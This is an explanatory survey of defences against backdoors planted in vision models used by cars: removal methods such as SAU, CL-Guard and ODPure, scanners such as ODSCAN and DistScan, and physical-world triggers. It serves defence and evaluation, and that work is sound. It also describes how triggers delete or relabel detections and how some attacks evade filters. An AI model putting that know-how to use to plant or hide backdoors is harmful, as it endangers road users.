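Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, describe adversarial fine-tuning as a prominent approach to repairing classifiers. It alternates between finding a small change δ that makes the model misread a clean image and training the model to label the changed image correctly:

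min over θ of [max over δ of ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)]

Here θ is the model's weights, and the method limits the size of δ. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to cause an error is often through the shortcut that the trigger uses, so training against such errors should weaken that shortcut. The defender does not need to recover the trigger first or know the target class.

The changes to the images may also exploit ordinary weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. In one earlier study, at most 61% of the changed images were classified as the target class. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) therefore searches for changes that produce the same wrong label in both the original model and the partly repaired one. A planted backdoor is more likely to produce this agreement than an ordinary adversarial example.

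FT-SAM, a related method from 2023, perturbs the weights instead of the image. At each step it finds a small change to the weights that increases the loss on clean images, then trains the model to stay accurate despite that change. It allows larger changes to larger weights, because neurons with large weights tended to respond more strongly to triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly altered the size of these weights, so FT-SAM is designed to move the weights further from their starting values.

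### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-Guard*, identify the neurons that matter most for the ordinary task and rebuild the model around them:

1. Measure how much each neuron contributes to the output on clean images, and compare these contributions within and across classes. The comparison is needed because a backdoor neuron can look important for the target class.
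2. Keep the most important neurons, typically about 30% of the total, and add randomly chosen ones of middling importance until the set reaches 60%. Test the accuracy of several such sets and keep the best.
3. Switch off the remaining neurons and train on clean images.
4. Train this sparse network together with a second network that uses all the weights. Each learns from the other's outputs, which helps to recover the accuracy lost in the third step.

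Xiao and colleagues report that CL-Guard averaged 95.42% on a summary score called the Security Effectiveness Index, a 21.23% improvement over FT-SAM. They describe settings for a clean set one-tenth the size of the training data, which for GTSRB would be about 3,900 images, more than many buyers have. Like fine-pruning, the method also assumes that the backdoor mostly uses neurons the ordinary task doesn't need.

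The TrojAI programme produced two other methods. ETF-FT replaces the final layer's weights with fixed rows separated by equal angles. For *N* classes the cosine of each angle is −1/(*N* − 1), so three rows would be 120 degrees apart. The defender then fine-tunes all the other layers on a small clean dataset. Networks tend towards this arrangement during long training, and the developers found that backdoors disturb it.

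Replacing the final layer may not be enough. Feature shift tuning, an earlier method, also gives that layer new random values and pushes it away from the old ones during training. In the comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, it stopped slightly more attacks than ordinary fine-tuning but was worse at restoring correct labels.

MergeGuard, the other TrojAI method, shrinks a network by gradually replacing the non-linear function between two fully connected layers with a linear one. Two linear layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ can then merge into a single layer, since *W*₂(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*. The smaller network has less capacity for behaviour unnecessary for the ordinary task. Reese and colleagues report that MergeGuard runs up to 17.7 times faster than other methods, but they give no attack success rates for it or for ETF-FT.

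### Comparisons on road signs

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench, a public collection of code and results, to test methods under the same conditions. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on GTSRB and three other datasets, with four network architectures and five poisoning rates. Some models, including the ordinary and fine-pruned ones, had a clean set made up of 5% of the training data.

For an 18-layer ResNet with 5% of its training data poisoned, most defences reduced attack success without a large loss of clean accuracy. Most easily removed the backdoor triggered by a BadNets patch, but a backdoor triggered by a faint picture blended into the whole image was much harder to remove on all four datasets.

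Restoring correct labels for triggered images was harder on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten, and harder still on datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has more ways to misclassify a triggered image, even after it stops predicting the attacker's label.

Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code for a larger study with fewer clean images. They tested 16 methods against eight attacks on three datasets, including GTSRB, with four architectures and three poisoning rates. They gave each method 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, which is 86, 430 or 4,300 images for GTSRB. They repeated each test with ten random selections of clean images, for 122,236 experiments in total.

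None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning at stopping attacks and restoring correct labels. But both lost more clean accuracy, and how well they restored labels still varied widely.

#### The size of the clean set

With fewer clean images, FT-SAM, NAD and PBE, another adversarial method, lost considerably more clean accuracy and restored fewer correct labels. SAU's results worsened less. These methods can adjust every weight in the network, so with two images per class they easily overfit those images.

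Pruning was less sensitive because it mostly switches neurons on or off. ANP's clean accuracy and recovery hardly changed, although more attacks got through. A buyer with only a few images of each sign may therefore keep more accuracy by pruning, but cannot assume the backdoor is gone.

Most defences in BackdoorBench removed the BadNets patch easily, while Dunnett and colleagues found that results against it varied greatly for most methods other than FT-SAM and SAU. The size of the clean set may explain this difference. BackdoorBench's 5% clean set has about 46 images per class on GTSRB, far more than Dunnett and colleagues used in their two smaller settings.

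#### Choosing a method without seeing the trigger

The best method also depended on the architecture. SAU gave the most consistent results across the four networks. ANP left higher attack success rates on MobileNet, a small network designed for devices with limited computing power. CLP needs no clean images because it removes neurons that respond unusually strongly to changes in their input. It reduced clean accuracy much more on EfficientNet than on the other networks.

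Most removal methods have settings to tune. A researcher with triggered images can check which settings stop the attack, but a buyer without them can measure only clean accuracy. The settings with the highest clean accuracy may be those that change the model least and leave the backdoor intact. Setting aside clean images to compare settings also leaves fewer for the repair.

### TrojAI's street-sign track

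TrojAI scored removal methods by fidelity. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after removal, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ the clean accuracies, then

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

Suppose attack success falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and clean accuracy from 0.98 to 0.96. The fidelity is 0.947 × 0.980, or about 0.93. Despite this high score, the model still gives the attacker's label to one triggered sign in twenty.

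A second method that stopped the attack completely but lowered clean accuracy to 0.91 would also have a fidelity of 0.93. Yet the first method leaves a usable attack, while the second makes the car misread 9% of ordinary signs. Fidelity also does not measure whether the classifier gives triggered images their correct labels, so a triggered stop sign classified as "yield" counts as a success.

For clean models, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so the score depends only on the loss of accuracy. If half the models in a test are clean, a method that does nothing scores 0.5 on average.

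The table shows Reese and colleagues' results for the street-sign track of June 2024. SRI developed the rejection and correction methods.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Input rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

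The report's text gives the last score as 0.94, which is probably correct. If half the models were clean, and attack success and accuracy both started close to 100%, the formula gives 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94 for the three rows. On the same assumptions, pruning did barely better than leaving every model unchanged, because it ruined many of the clean ones.

Only pruning changed the classifier's weights. The other two methods add a second network at run time that compares each incoming image's activations with those of 300 reference images. The network either rejects the image or replaces its activations with corrected ones, which the classifier uses to produce a label. Activation correction stops most attacks but leaves the backdoor in place, so the backdoor would still work if somebody used the classifier without the second network.

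SRI also trained both run-time methods on examples that a buyer would not normally have. It used 288 labelled street-sign classifiers, half of them with planted patch triggers, and up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images from each. The scores do not show how well the methods would handle a type of trigger missing from that collection.

Activation correction is also less effective when the reference images come from another domain or include poisoned images. In a separate test on the September 2022 models, it left an attack success rate of 17.8% with reference images from the same domain. With images from another domain, the rate was 29.0%, and clean accuracy fell from about 97% to between 90% and 91%. When five of the 300 reference images were poisoned, the attack success rate was 25.7%.

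### What may remain after removal

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) both report that attackers can revive backdoors that removal had made almost inactive, apparently because part of the mechanism remains in the weights.

The 2026 paper proposes OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, rather than switching off individual neurons. Backdoors were harder to revive after OrthoPurify than after fine-pruning or CLP. The experiments used models that process both images and text, so the result may not apply to sign classifiers.

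Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Removal methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that no weakness remains, and stronger changes to the weights risk damaging ordinary performance. Most methods also rely on observations about particular backdoors, and Dunnett and colleagues found no such observation that held across all the attacks, datasets and architectures they tested. Proving that a backdoor has been removed would require an argument that does not depend on these observations.

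A buyer who has recovered a trigger can at least test the repaired model with that trigger and with copies that differ in size, colour and position. The buyer should also check that the model again labels the signs correctly. These tests provide little evidence of whether the model has a second trigger that the search missed. A buyer who later retrains the model for another task would need to repeat them.

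## Backdoors in object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a picture of a single sign. A car's camera records whole scenes, so the car also needs an object detector to find the signs, vehicles and pedestrians in them. A backdoor in an object detector can change an object's label, and it can also remove a pedestrian from the list of objects that the car reacts to.

### From candidate boxes to detections

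An object detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. Faster R-CNN, for example, generates around 17,100 candidates per image, according to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. Each candidate has a position, a size and a score from 0 to 1 for every class. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict positions and classes together.

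The detector then reduces the candidates to a short list:

1. Discard every box whose scores are all below a threshold.
2. Report the box with the highest score.
3. Discard the other boxes of the same class that overlap heavily with it, because they probably show the same object.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the boxes that are left.

This merging is called non-maximum suppression. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and one is 2 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, which gives 0.67.

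Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the detector finds most objects and reports few wrong boxes. A box normally counts as correct if it has the right class and an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. Because mAP is an average over classes, it can stay high even if the detector fails on one class. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes, so a detector that missed every person would lose at most 1.25 percentage points of mAP.

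### Deleted, added, moved and relabelled boxes

Reese and colleagues list four effects a trigger can have on an object detector. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the best candidate box on a pedestrian scores 0.9 for "person".

- A trigger deletes the box if it pushes the scores of all candidates on the pedestrian below 0.5. The detector then reports nothing there.
- A trigger adds a box if it pushes one candidate on an empty stretch of road above 0.5. The car may brake for an object that does not exist.
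- A trigger moves the box if it changes the coordinates, so that a pedestrian in the road seems to be on the pavement.
- A trigger relabels the box if it lowers the score for "person" and raises the score for another class.

A trigger's effect may be local or global. In one TrojAI example, a patch on a zebra hid that zebra from the detector, which still found the others in the picture. A global trigger can sit in the background and affect every object of a class. Some attacks disrupt all classes in the scene.

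Deletion and addition are enough to describe the other two effects. Let *F*(*x*) be the list of boxes and labels that the detector reports for image *x*, and *T*(*x*) the image with the trigger. A backdoor can make a true box *b* with label *y* disappear, make a false box *b*′ with label *t* appear, or do both:

(*b*, *y*) ∉ *F*(*T*(*x*)) and (*b*′, *t*) ∈ *F*(*T*(*x*))

If *b*′ equals *b* but *t* differs from *y*, the backdoor has relabelled the object. If *t* equals *y* but *b*′ differs from *b*, it has moved the object's box.

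It seems to be harder to plant a backdoor that reliably deletes boxes than one that relabels them. Dunnett and colleagues (2026) report that several published attacks failed to hide objects dependably even when a very large share of the training data was poisoned. BadDet, a relabelling attack from 2022, did work, but often left the original label on the object beside the false one. Deletion is probably harder partly because it has to suppress every candidate box on the object, while an added label needs only one candidate above the threshold. Later attacks overcame this difficulty, so it gives defenders little protection.

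### Why scanners for classifiers do not carry over

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern per class, or one per pair of classes if the trigger works only on a single source class. For an object detector, the scanner also has to choose which object to attack, where to put the pattern, and which of the thousands of candidate boxes should change. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of source and target classes, before any choice of box.

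Reese and colleagues report that each scanner had ten minutes per model in the first TrojAI round for object detectors, but existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

Some problems in scanning object detectors for backdoors would remain even with more computing time. A detector's training loss adds up errors over many boxes, most of them on background, so the gradient for one pedestrian can be obscured by the rest. A backdoor that makes the detector miss an object also has no target class, so a scanner that looks for patterns leading to a particular wrong label may never test for it.

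### ODSCAN

ODSCAN, which the Purdue-led TrojAI team published in 2024, adapts trigger inversion to object detectors by discarding unlikely possibilities early. Reese and colleagues describe its procedure:

1. Run a few clean images through the model and select the pairs of source and target classes that a backdoor is most likely to connect.
2. For each pair, place a trial trigger near an object of the source class. Adjust it for a few steps so that all candidate boxes move towards the target class.
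3. Find the boxes whose score for the target class now stands out, and continue the search with those alone. Repeat this selection as the search proceeds.
4. Keep the trial trigger in the shape of a polygon throughout, but let the polygon change shape.
5. Test the recovered trigger on images. Flag the model if the trigger succeeds often enough and the resulting boxes have high enough confidence.

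Narrowing the set of boxes works because a patch mainly affects boxes near it, and neighbouring candidates tend to respond alike. The restriction to polygons rules out patterns covering the whole image. Reese and colleagues justify this by noting that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but would have to change the entire scene to apply a pattern to every pixel.

ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds to scan a model. Its evaluation covered 594 models from the two TrojAI rounds, 290 of them backdoored, with four architectures and six kinds of backdoor. Its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification.

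#### The two TrojAI rounds

TrojAI held two rounds for object detectors. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, the first used two detector architectures and the second used three.

| Round | Public models | Hidden test models | Best trigger inversion, ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

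The Purdue team achieved both scores. In the first round, a customised version of ODSCAN came first and the standard version came second with 0.951. That round used a single dataset, which Reese and colleagues say favoured scanners that learn from labelled models. The second round mixed several datasets and architectures, and ODSCAN's score was 21.4% better than the next team's.

These scores match or slightly exceed the 0.91 to 0.93 that the best trigger inversion achieved on sign classifiers in 2020 and 2021, although detectors are harder to search. The triggers in the detectors were probably easier to anticipate, because a scanner could concentrate on patches, whereas the triggers in the sign classifiers could be colour filters over the whole image. The scores also combine all the backdoor effects, so they do not show how well ODSCAN finds a backdoor that deletes bounding boxes.

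#### Adversarial patches

Reese and colleagues report that adversarial patches can also succeed on more than 50% of images in naturally trained object detectors with no planted backdoor. If an attacker trains a backdoor to respond only to one exact pattern, ODSCAN recovers an imperfect copy of that pattern, which often succeeds on only 50% to 70% of images.

A recovered patch that works 60% of the time could therefore be a poor copy of a planted trigger or a good adversarial patch. The two can't be distinguished by success rate alone, so ODSCAN also examines the confidence of the boxes. Natural triggers cause the same problem in sign classifiers, but it is easier to handle there because the planted triggers in those tests worked almost every time.

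#### Django

Django (2023), by some of the same researchers, also reconstructs triggers. It weights thousands of candidate boxes with a Gaussian function so that the search concentrates on those most likely to reveal the backdoor. Like ODSCAN, it needs access to the model's weights. Dunnett and colleagues point out that both methods assume a backdoor tied to one source class, while several newer attacks affect objects of any class.

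### Counting predictions before the merging

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) introduced DistScan, which scans a detector for backdoors without searching for a trigger. The method is based on the assumption that the classes of a clean detector's candidate boxes roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data. If 50% of the training objects are people, about 50% of the candidate boxes should be labeled as people. Training on poisoned images distorts these shares, and the distortion appears even in images without the trigger.

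The defender runs clean images through the detector, collects the candidate boxes before the merging and discards those with a confidence below 0.0005. Let *q* be the share of each class among the remaining boxes, *p* its share in the training data, and *m* the average of *p* and *q*. DistScan calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*D* = ½Σ*p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½Σ*q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

with both sums over the classes, and flags the model if *D* is above a threshold. Suppose the training data contains 50% people, 30% cars and 20% signs. A detector with shares of 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of about 0.0003. If a backdoor raised the share of people to 70% and lowered the others to 18% and 12%, the divergence would be about 0.03, a hundred times larger.

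Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on COCO and PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes. Each backdoor affected the whole scene. The table shows the share of models correctly identified as backdoored or clean. Each test used 18 backdoored and 18 clean models.

| Effect of the trigger | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
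| Objects disappear | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Many false objects appear | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Objects get one wrong label | 100% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% |

The average is 96.99%. ODSCAN flagged none of these models, backdoored or clean, so its accuracy was 50% in every test. It looks for a change from one class to another near the trigger, but these backdoors affected all classes everywhere. Some triggers also had a chessboard pattern, while ODSCAN looked for a patch of a single colour.

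DistScan's result probably overstates how well it would work for a buyer. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the models they were testing, although they also tried setting it with clean models alone. With only 18 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15% even if the test produced no false alarms. They also kept only the most destructive backdoors, those that reduced mAP below 5% when the trigger was present. In a further test on 360 VOC models, which included backdoors that added, deleted or relabelled individual objects, DistScan's mean ROC-AUC was 0.87. ODSCAN scored 0.58, so ODSCAN's weakness was not limited to scene-wide attacks.

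The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. Faster R-CNN also required images cropped around single objects, while YOLOv5 worked best with whole scenes. A buyer without backdoored models to test settings on could easily choose poor ones.

DistScan needs the detector's candidate boxes, which a sealed unit would not output, and the class frequencies of the training data, which the buyer has to get from the supplier. It does not need the weights. It leaves the detector unchanged, so a clean model loses no accuracy.

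### Checking scenes at run time

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* proposes TRACE, an input filter that needs only the detector's output boxes and their scores. It runs two tests on each scene because a trigger that adds a box leaves a visible object to examine, while one that deletes a box does not.

TRACE finds added or relabelled objects by faintly blending the scene with about 30 unrelated backgrounds and measuring how much each object's score varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so a real car's score changes when the scene is blended with, for example, a volcano. The score of a false object produced by a trigger depends almost entirely on the trigger, so it hardly changes.

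Stop signs all look alike, so a detector recognises them almost regardless of context, much as it would recognise a trigger. To avoid flagging them by mistake, TRACE takes each object that the detector finds with suspicious consistency, compares it with a reference picture of its reported class, and treats it as benign if the two look similar enough.

TRACE uses stop signs to find objects that a trigger has hidden from the detector. It pastes small pictures of a stop sign at many random positions and records the detector's score for each. In a clean scene, the detector recognises the sign almost anywhere. A trigger that deletes an object's box also tends to suppress other boxes nearby, so the sign's score falls sharply near the trigger. When the sign covers the trigger completely, the score recovers and the hidden object may reappear.

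If *v*₁ is the variation in the pasted-sign test and *v*₂ the lowest variance of any object in the background test, the suspicion score is

σ(*v*₁) − σ(*v*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A large *v*₁ points to a hidden object, and a small *v*₂ to a false one.

The tests covered seven attacks on COCO, VOC and a set of synthetic traffic-sign scenes. For a standard deletion attack on COCO and VOC, TRACE's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. For added boxes, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. On the traffic-sign scenes with a YOLO detector, TRACE averaged 0.91 over all seven attacks, compared with 0.65 for Detector Cleanse, an earlier filter for object detectors, and 0.54 for STRIP.

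As with the filters for sign classifiers, these scores are far too low for checking every frame. TRACE doesn't change the detector's boxes, but a car that discarded flagged scenes would lose correct detections with every false alarm.

Computing time is another obstacle. With the recommended settings, TRACE runs the detector about 80 extra times per scene, 30 for the backgrounds and 50 for the pasted signs. A detector that takes 20 milliseconds per frame would need about 1.6 extra seconds per scene. Dunnett and colleagues consider this much computation prohibitive for checking every input.

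TRACE also depends on triggered scenes varying in an unusual way. When a deletion attack was designed to make them vary more like clean scenes, TRACE's ROC-AUC fell to 0.58, and the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The paper presents the drop in attack success as evidence that TRACE is resistant, but an attack that hides objects that often would still be dangerous on a road.

### Agreement among corrupted copies

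A car that discards a suspicious scene loses sight of everything in it. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, instead try to destroy the trigger and recover the correct boxes. They found that ordinary objects become harder to detect at a similar rate under many kinds of image damage, while a trigger may survive one kind and fail under another. Their method has four steps:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise, snow and fog) at three strengths.
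2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model trained on other images.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies and collect the boxes.
4. Group boxes of the same class that lie close together. Discard groups that are too small, and report the box with the highest score from each remaining group.

The distance between two boxes is 1 minus their intersection over union, plus a term for the distance between their centres. The minimum group size is ten, so a false box that appears in only a few of the 45 copies is discarded. An object that the trigger hid is restored if the detector finds it in enough copies.

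Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on VOC and COCO with "person" as the attacker's target class, so the deletion results are directly relevant to missed pedestrians. The table shows the success rate of deletion attacks with three triggers, before and after purification.

| Detector and dataset | Chessboard patch | Plain white patch | Picture of a toy ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% → 20.8% | 71.1% → 44.0% | 98.5% → 35.1% |
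| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% → 18.9% | 49.9% → 24.4% | 57.7% → 17.8% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 96.1% → 56.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% → 28.0% | 86.6% → 38.5% | 76.1% → 21.3% |

Zeng and colleagues designed their main tests for the chessboard trigger, but even with it, deletion still succeeded in about a fifth to a quarter of attempts. The white patch was harder to remove, probably because it has no fine texture for the damage to destroy. The paper's text gives a reduction of over 60% for white patches, but its detailed results show relative reductions of 22% to 56% across all effects. A plain sticker is also among the easiest triggers to put on a real object.

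Attacks that add boxes seemed much easier to defend against. With the chessboard trigger, ODPure reduced their success rate to 0% in all four tests. However, the patch for adding boxes measured 15 by 15 pixels and the one for deleting them 29 by 29, so size may explain part of the difference. When all the white patches measured 15 by 15, addition still succeeded 37.0% to 57.0% of the time, no better than deletion. The success rate of relabelling with the chessboard fell to about 2% for YOLOv5 and 17% for Faster R-CNN.

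In the main tests, purification lowered mAP by at most 2.7 percentage points and sometimes raised it, by up to 4.7, compared with the detector's mAP on clean images. The gains probably came from the restoration step, which also repairs ordinary flaws in the photographs. Most of ODPure's parts proved necessary. Without restoration, for example, deletion attacks on VOC still succeeded 88.2% of the time. ZIP, a purifier designed for classifiers, stopped relabelling attacks on COCO almost as well as ODPure but reduced mAP from 52.8% to 30.6%.

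ODPure's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about 15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time. A manufacturer could use ODPure to examine recorded scenes, for example after a near miss, but not to steer a car. Zeng and colleagues expect faster diffusion models to shorten the delay.

### Repairing the detector

Repairing a detector before delivery adds no delay on the road. Dunnett and colleagues adapted adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model to resist harmful changes to clean images, to handle both backdoors that relabel boxes and those that delete them. The defender needs the detector's weights and a small clean dataset, but does not need to know the trigger or which effect it has.

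For each training image, the method selects one object and searches for a faint change to the pixels inside its box. Only the candidate boxes that match this object count in the search, so the background cannot drown out the signal. Let τ be the detection threshold, *s*ₘ the highest score for any class and *s*ᵥ the highest score for a wrong class. The search has two aims:

- relabelling, with the loss *L*₁ = ln(1 + e^(τ − *s*ᵥ)), which falls as a wrong class approaches and passes the threshold;
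- deletion, with the loss *L*₂ = ln(1 + e^(*s*ₘ − τ)), which falls as all the scores drop below it.

The method gives more weight to whichever aim is closer to success, on the assumption that a backdoor makes its own effect easier to produce. The weight for relabelling is e^−*L*₁ / (e^−*L*₁ + e^−*L*₂). If τ is 0.5, *s*ᵥ is 0.4 and *s*ₘ is 0.9, relabelling gets 54% of the weight and deletion 46%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither aim can get more than about 73%, so the search always pursues both. A further term favours results in which a single wrong class dominates.

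The defender then trains the detector on the original and the altered image. Two extra terms push the correct class above the threshold and all wrong classes below it. Dunnett and colleagues call this form of the search soft-branch minimisation. They compared it with loss maximisation, a simpler form that makes the classification of the chosen object as wrong as possible.

#### Results on road signs

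The tests used three detectors, including the transformer-based DINO, on VOC and on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street scenes from around the world. For the deletion tests, Dunnett and colleagues used BadDet+, their own attack, which hides objects reliably. The table shows median results on the Mapillary signs with 100 clean images. "Filtered" means the method gave priority to objects that the detector already recognised clearly.

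| Repair | Relabelling still succeeds | Deletion still succeeds | mAP kept: relabelling, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss maximisation, random objects, no extra terms | 5.7% | 9.1% | 101%, 102% |
| Loss maximisation, filtered, extra terms | 0.9% | 11.2% | 94%, 98% |
| Soft-branch, filtered, no extra terms | 23.9% | 13.8% | 97%, 99% |
| Soft-branch, filtered, extra terms | 1.4% | 25.1% | 89%, 93% |

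Dunnett and colleagues recommend the soft-branch version as the most reliable when the defender does not know the attacker's aim. On these road signs, however, loss maximisation with the same extra terms stopped more attacks of both kinds and kept more accuracy. Support for the recommendation comes mainly from results on VOC, where the soft-branch version was better against relabelling, and from tests with very little data. With about 25 clean Mapillary images, the overall median attack success rate was 10.8% for the soft-branch version and 43.3% for loss maximisation.

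The extra terms helped greatly against relabelling attacks but made deletion attacks more successful in all four Mapillary comparisons. A safety engineer who is mainly worried about missed objects might therefore leave the terms out. On VOC, the choice hardly affected deletion attacks, which still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time after every version of the repair.

The backdoor may not account for all of this remaining rate. The study counts a deletion as successful whenever the detector fails to report a triggered object under its correct class, and this count includes objects the detector would have missed anyway.

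Repairs designed for classifiers did much worse. The overall median attack success rate on Mapillary was 72.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 87.0% after pruning alone and 65.3% after FT-SAM, one of the better methods for classifiers. Pruning more neurons made deletion attacks succeed more often. This is expected, since damaging a detector tends to make it miss objects, which is the aim of a deletion attack.

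The repaired detectors gave similar median results on photographs of signs with real stickers, but the rate at which they recovered the correct label varied more. Tests of physical triggers examine more broadly how triggers behave outside digital images.

### Effects tested and missed pedestrians

The newer methods cover different effects, and only some of the experiments involved roads.

| Method | Deleted | Added | Moved | Relabelled | Road images |
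|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistScan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| TRACE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Synthetic traffic signs |
| ODPure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mapillary and photographed signs |

VOC and COCO include people and cars, but they contain general photographs, not views from a moving vehicle. None of the four studies separately tested backdoors that move a bounding box, though TrojAI trained models with that effect in both synthetic and real scenes. A moved box could be as dangerous as a deleted one if it placed a pedestrian outside the car's path, and there would be no missing object to reveal the error.

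For deletion attacks, the success rate that remains after a defense is hard to translate into risk. Suppose a purified or repaired detector still misses a triggered pedestrian in 25% of images. If misses were independent between frames, the detector would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only about one time in a thousand, and tracking software could fill in the missed detections. But if the outcome depends on the person's clothing or the sticker's position, it may be nearly the same in every frame, and the detector would miss about one such pedestrian in four in nearly every frame. VOC and COCO consist of separate photographs, so experiments on them cannot distinguish these two cases.

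## Physical triggers, lane detection and complete driving models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the trigger by editing an image's pixels. On a road, a camera has to capture the trigger. A physical trigger is an object or marking in the scene, such as the yellow Post-it on the stop sign in the BadNets photograph.

### What the camera does to a trigger

A digital trigger is the same in every image because the function *T* adds a fixed pattern. With a physical trigger, the network receives the image *c*(*S*, *v*), where *c* is the camera, *S* is the scene including the trigger object, and *v* is the viewing conditions (distance, angle, light and movement). These conditions change from frame to frame, so the attack success rate is an average over them, and a rate measured at 10 metres may not hold at 60 metres.

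Distance has the largest effect on a trigger's size in the image. An object of width *w* at distance *d* spans about *Fw*/*d* pixels, where *F* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *F* is 3,000, a Post-it 7.6 centimetres wide spans 23 pixels at 10 metres but only 4 at 60 metres. Many networks shrink the image before processing it. If they shrink it to a third of its width, the Post-it spans about 8 pixels at 10 metres and 1 pixel at 60 metres.

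Viewing a sticker from 60 degrees to the side halves its apparent width. Movement also blurs it, especially at close range. Suppose a car passes a sign 3 metres to its side at 80 km/h, with a camera exposure of a hundredth of a second. At 10 metres, the sign moves about 20 pixels across the image during the exposure, almost the width of the Post-it. At 60 metres, it moves less than one pixel. The sticker therefore becomes more blurred as it gets larger in the image, although a shorter exposure in daylight would reduce the blur.

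These changes can stop a trigger from working, but they also hinder defences that assume a fixed pattern. Neural Cleanse searches for one mask that works at the same pixels in every image. STRIP, the filter that blends each image with others, can detect a trigger only if it is strong enough to survive the blending.

### Standard defences against real objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested four defences on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without objects such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. They trained models in which one of these objects was the trigger, and ran each defence's published code.

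The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of poisoned or triggered images that the other methods found.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
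| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

STRIP missed no triggered images in its developers' test on road signs. With real objects as triggers, it missed 59% to 89% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. Wenger and colleagues explain that a real object has less contrast than a digital patch and fades when STRIP blends the image with another picture. The model then gives the blends a range of labels, as it would for a clean image.

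Activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images, and a clean image was more likely to be flagged than a poisoned one. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. The paper's explanation is that real objects activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. The correlation between activations for clean and triggered images ranged from 0.33 to 0.86.

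The amount of poison may also explain part of the failure. A quarter of the training images were poisoned, all with the same label. If the clean images were split evenly among the ten people, the target class would have 7.5 clean images for every 25 poisoned ones, making it about 77% poisoned. In such a class, activation clustering and spectral signatures would both tend to flag the clean images as poisoned, even with a digital trigger.

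The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP do not have this problem. STRIP's failure is the most likely to carry over to road signs, because any sticker that appears pale or small in the camera image could fade in the same way. The figures should not be applied to cars, because the volunteers stood close to the camera, the models distinguished only ten people, and the triggers worked well only on the face, which the networks used to tell people apart.

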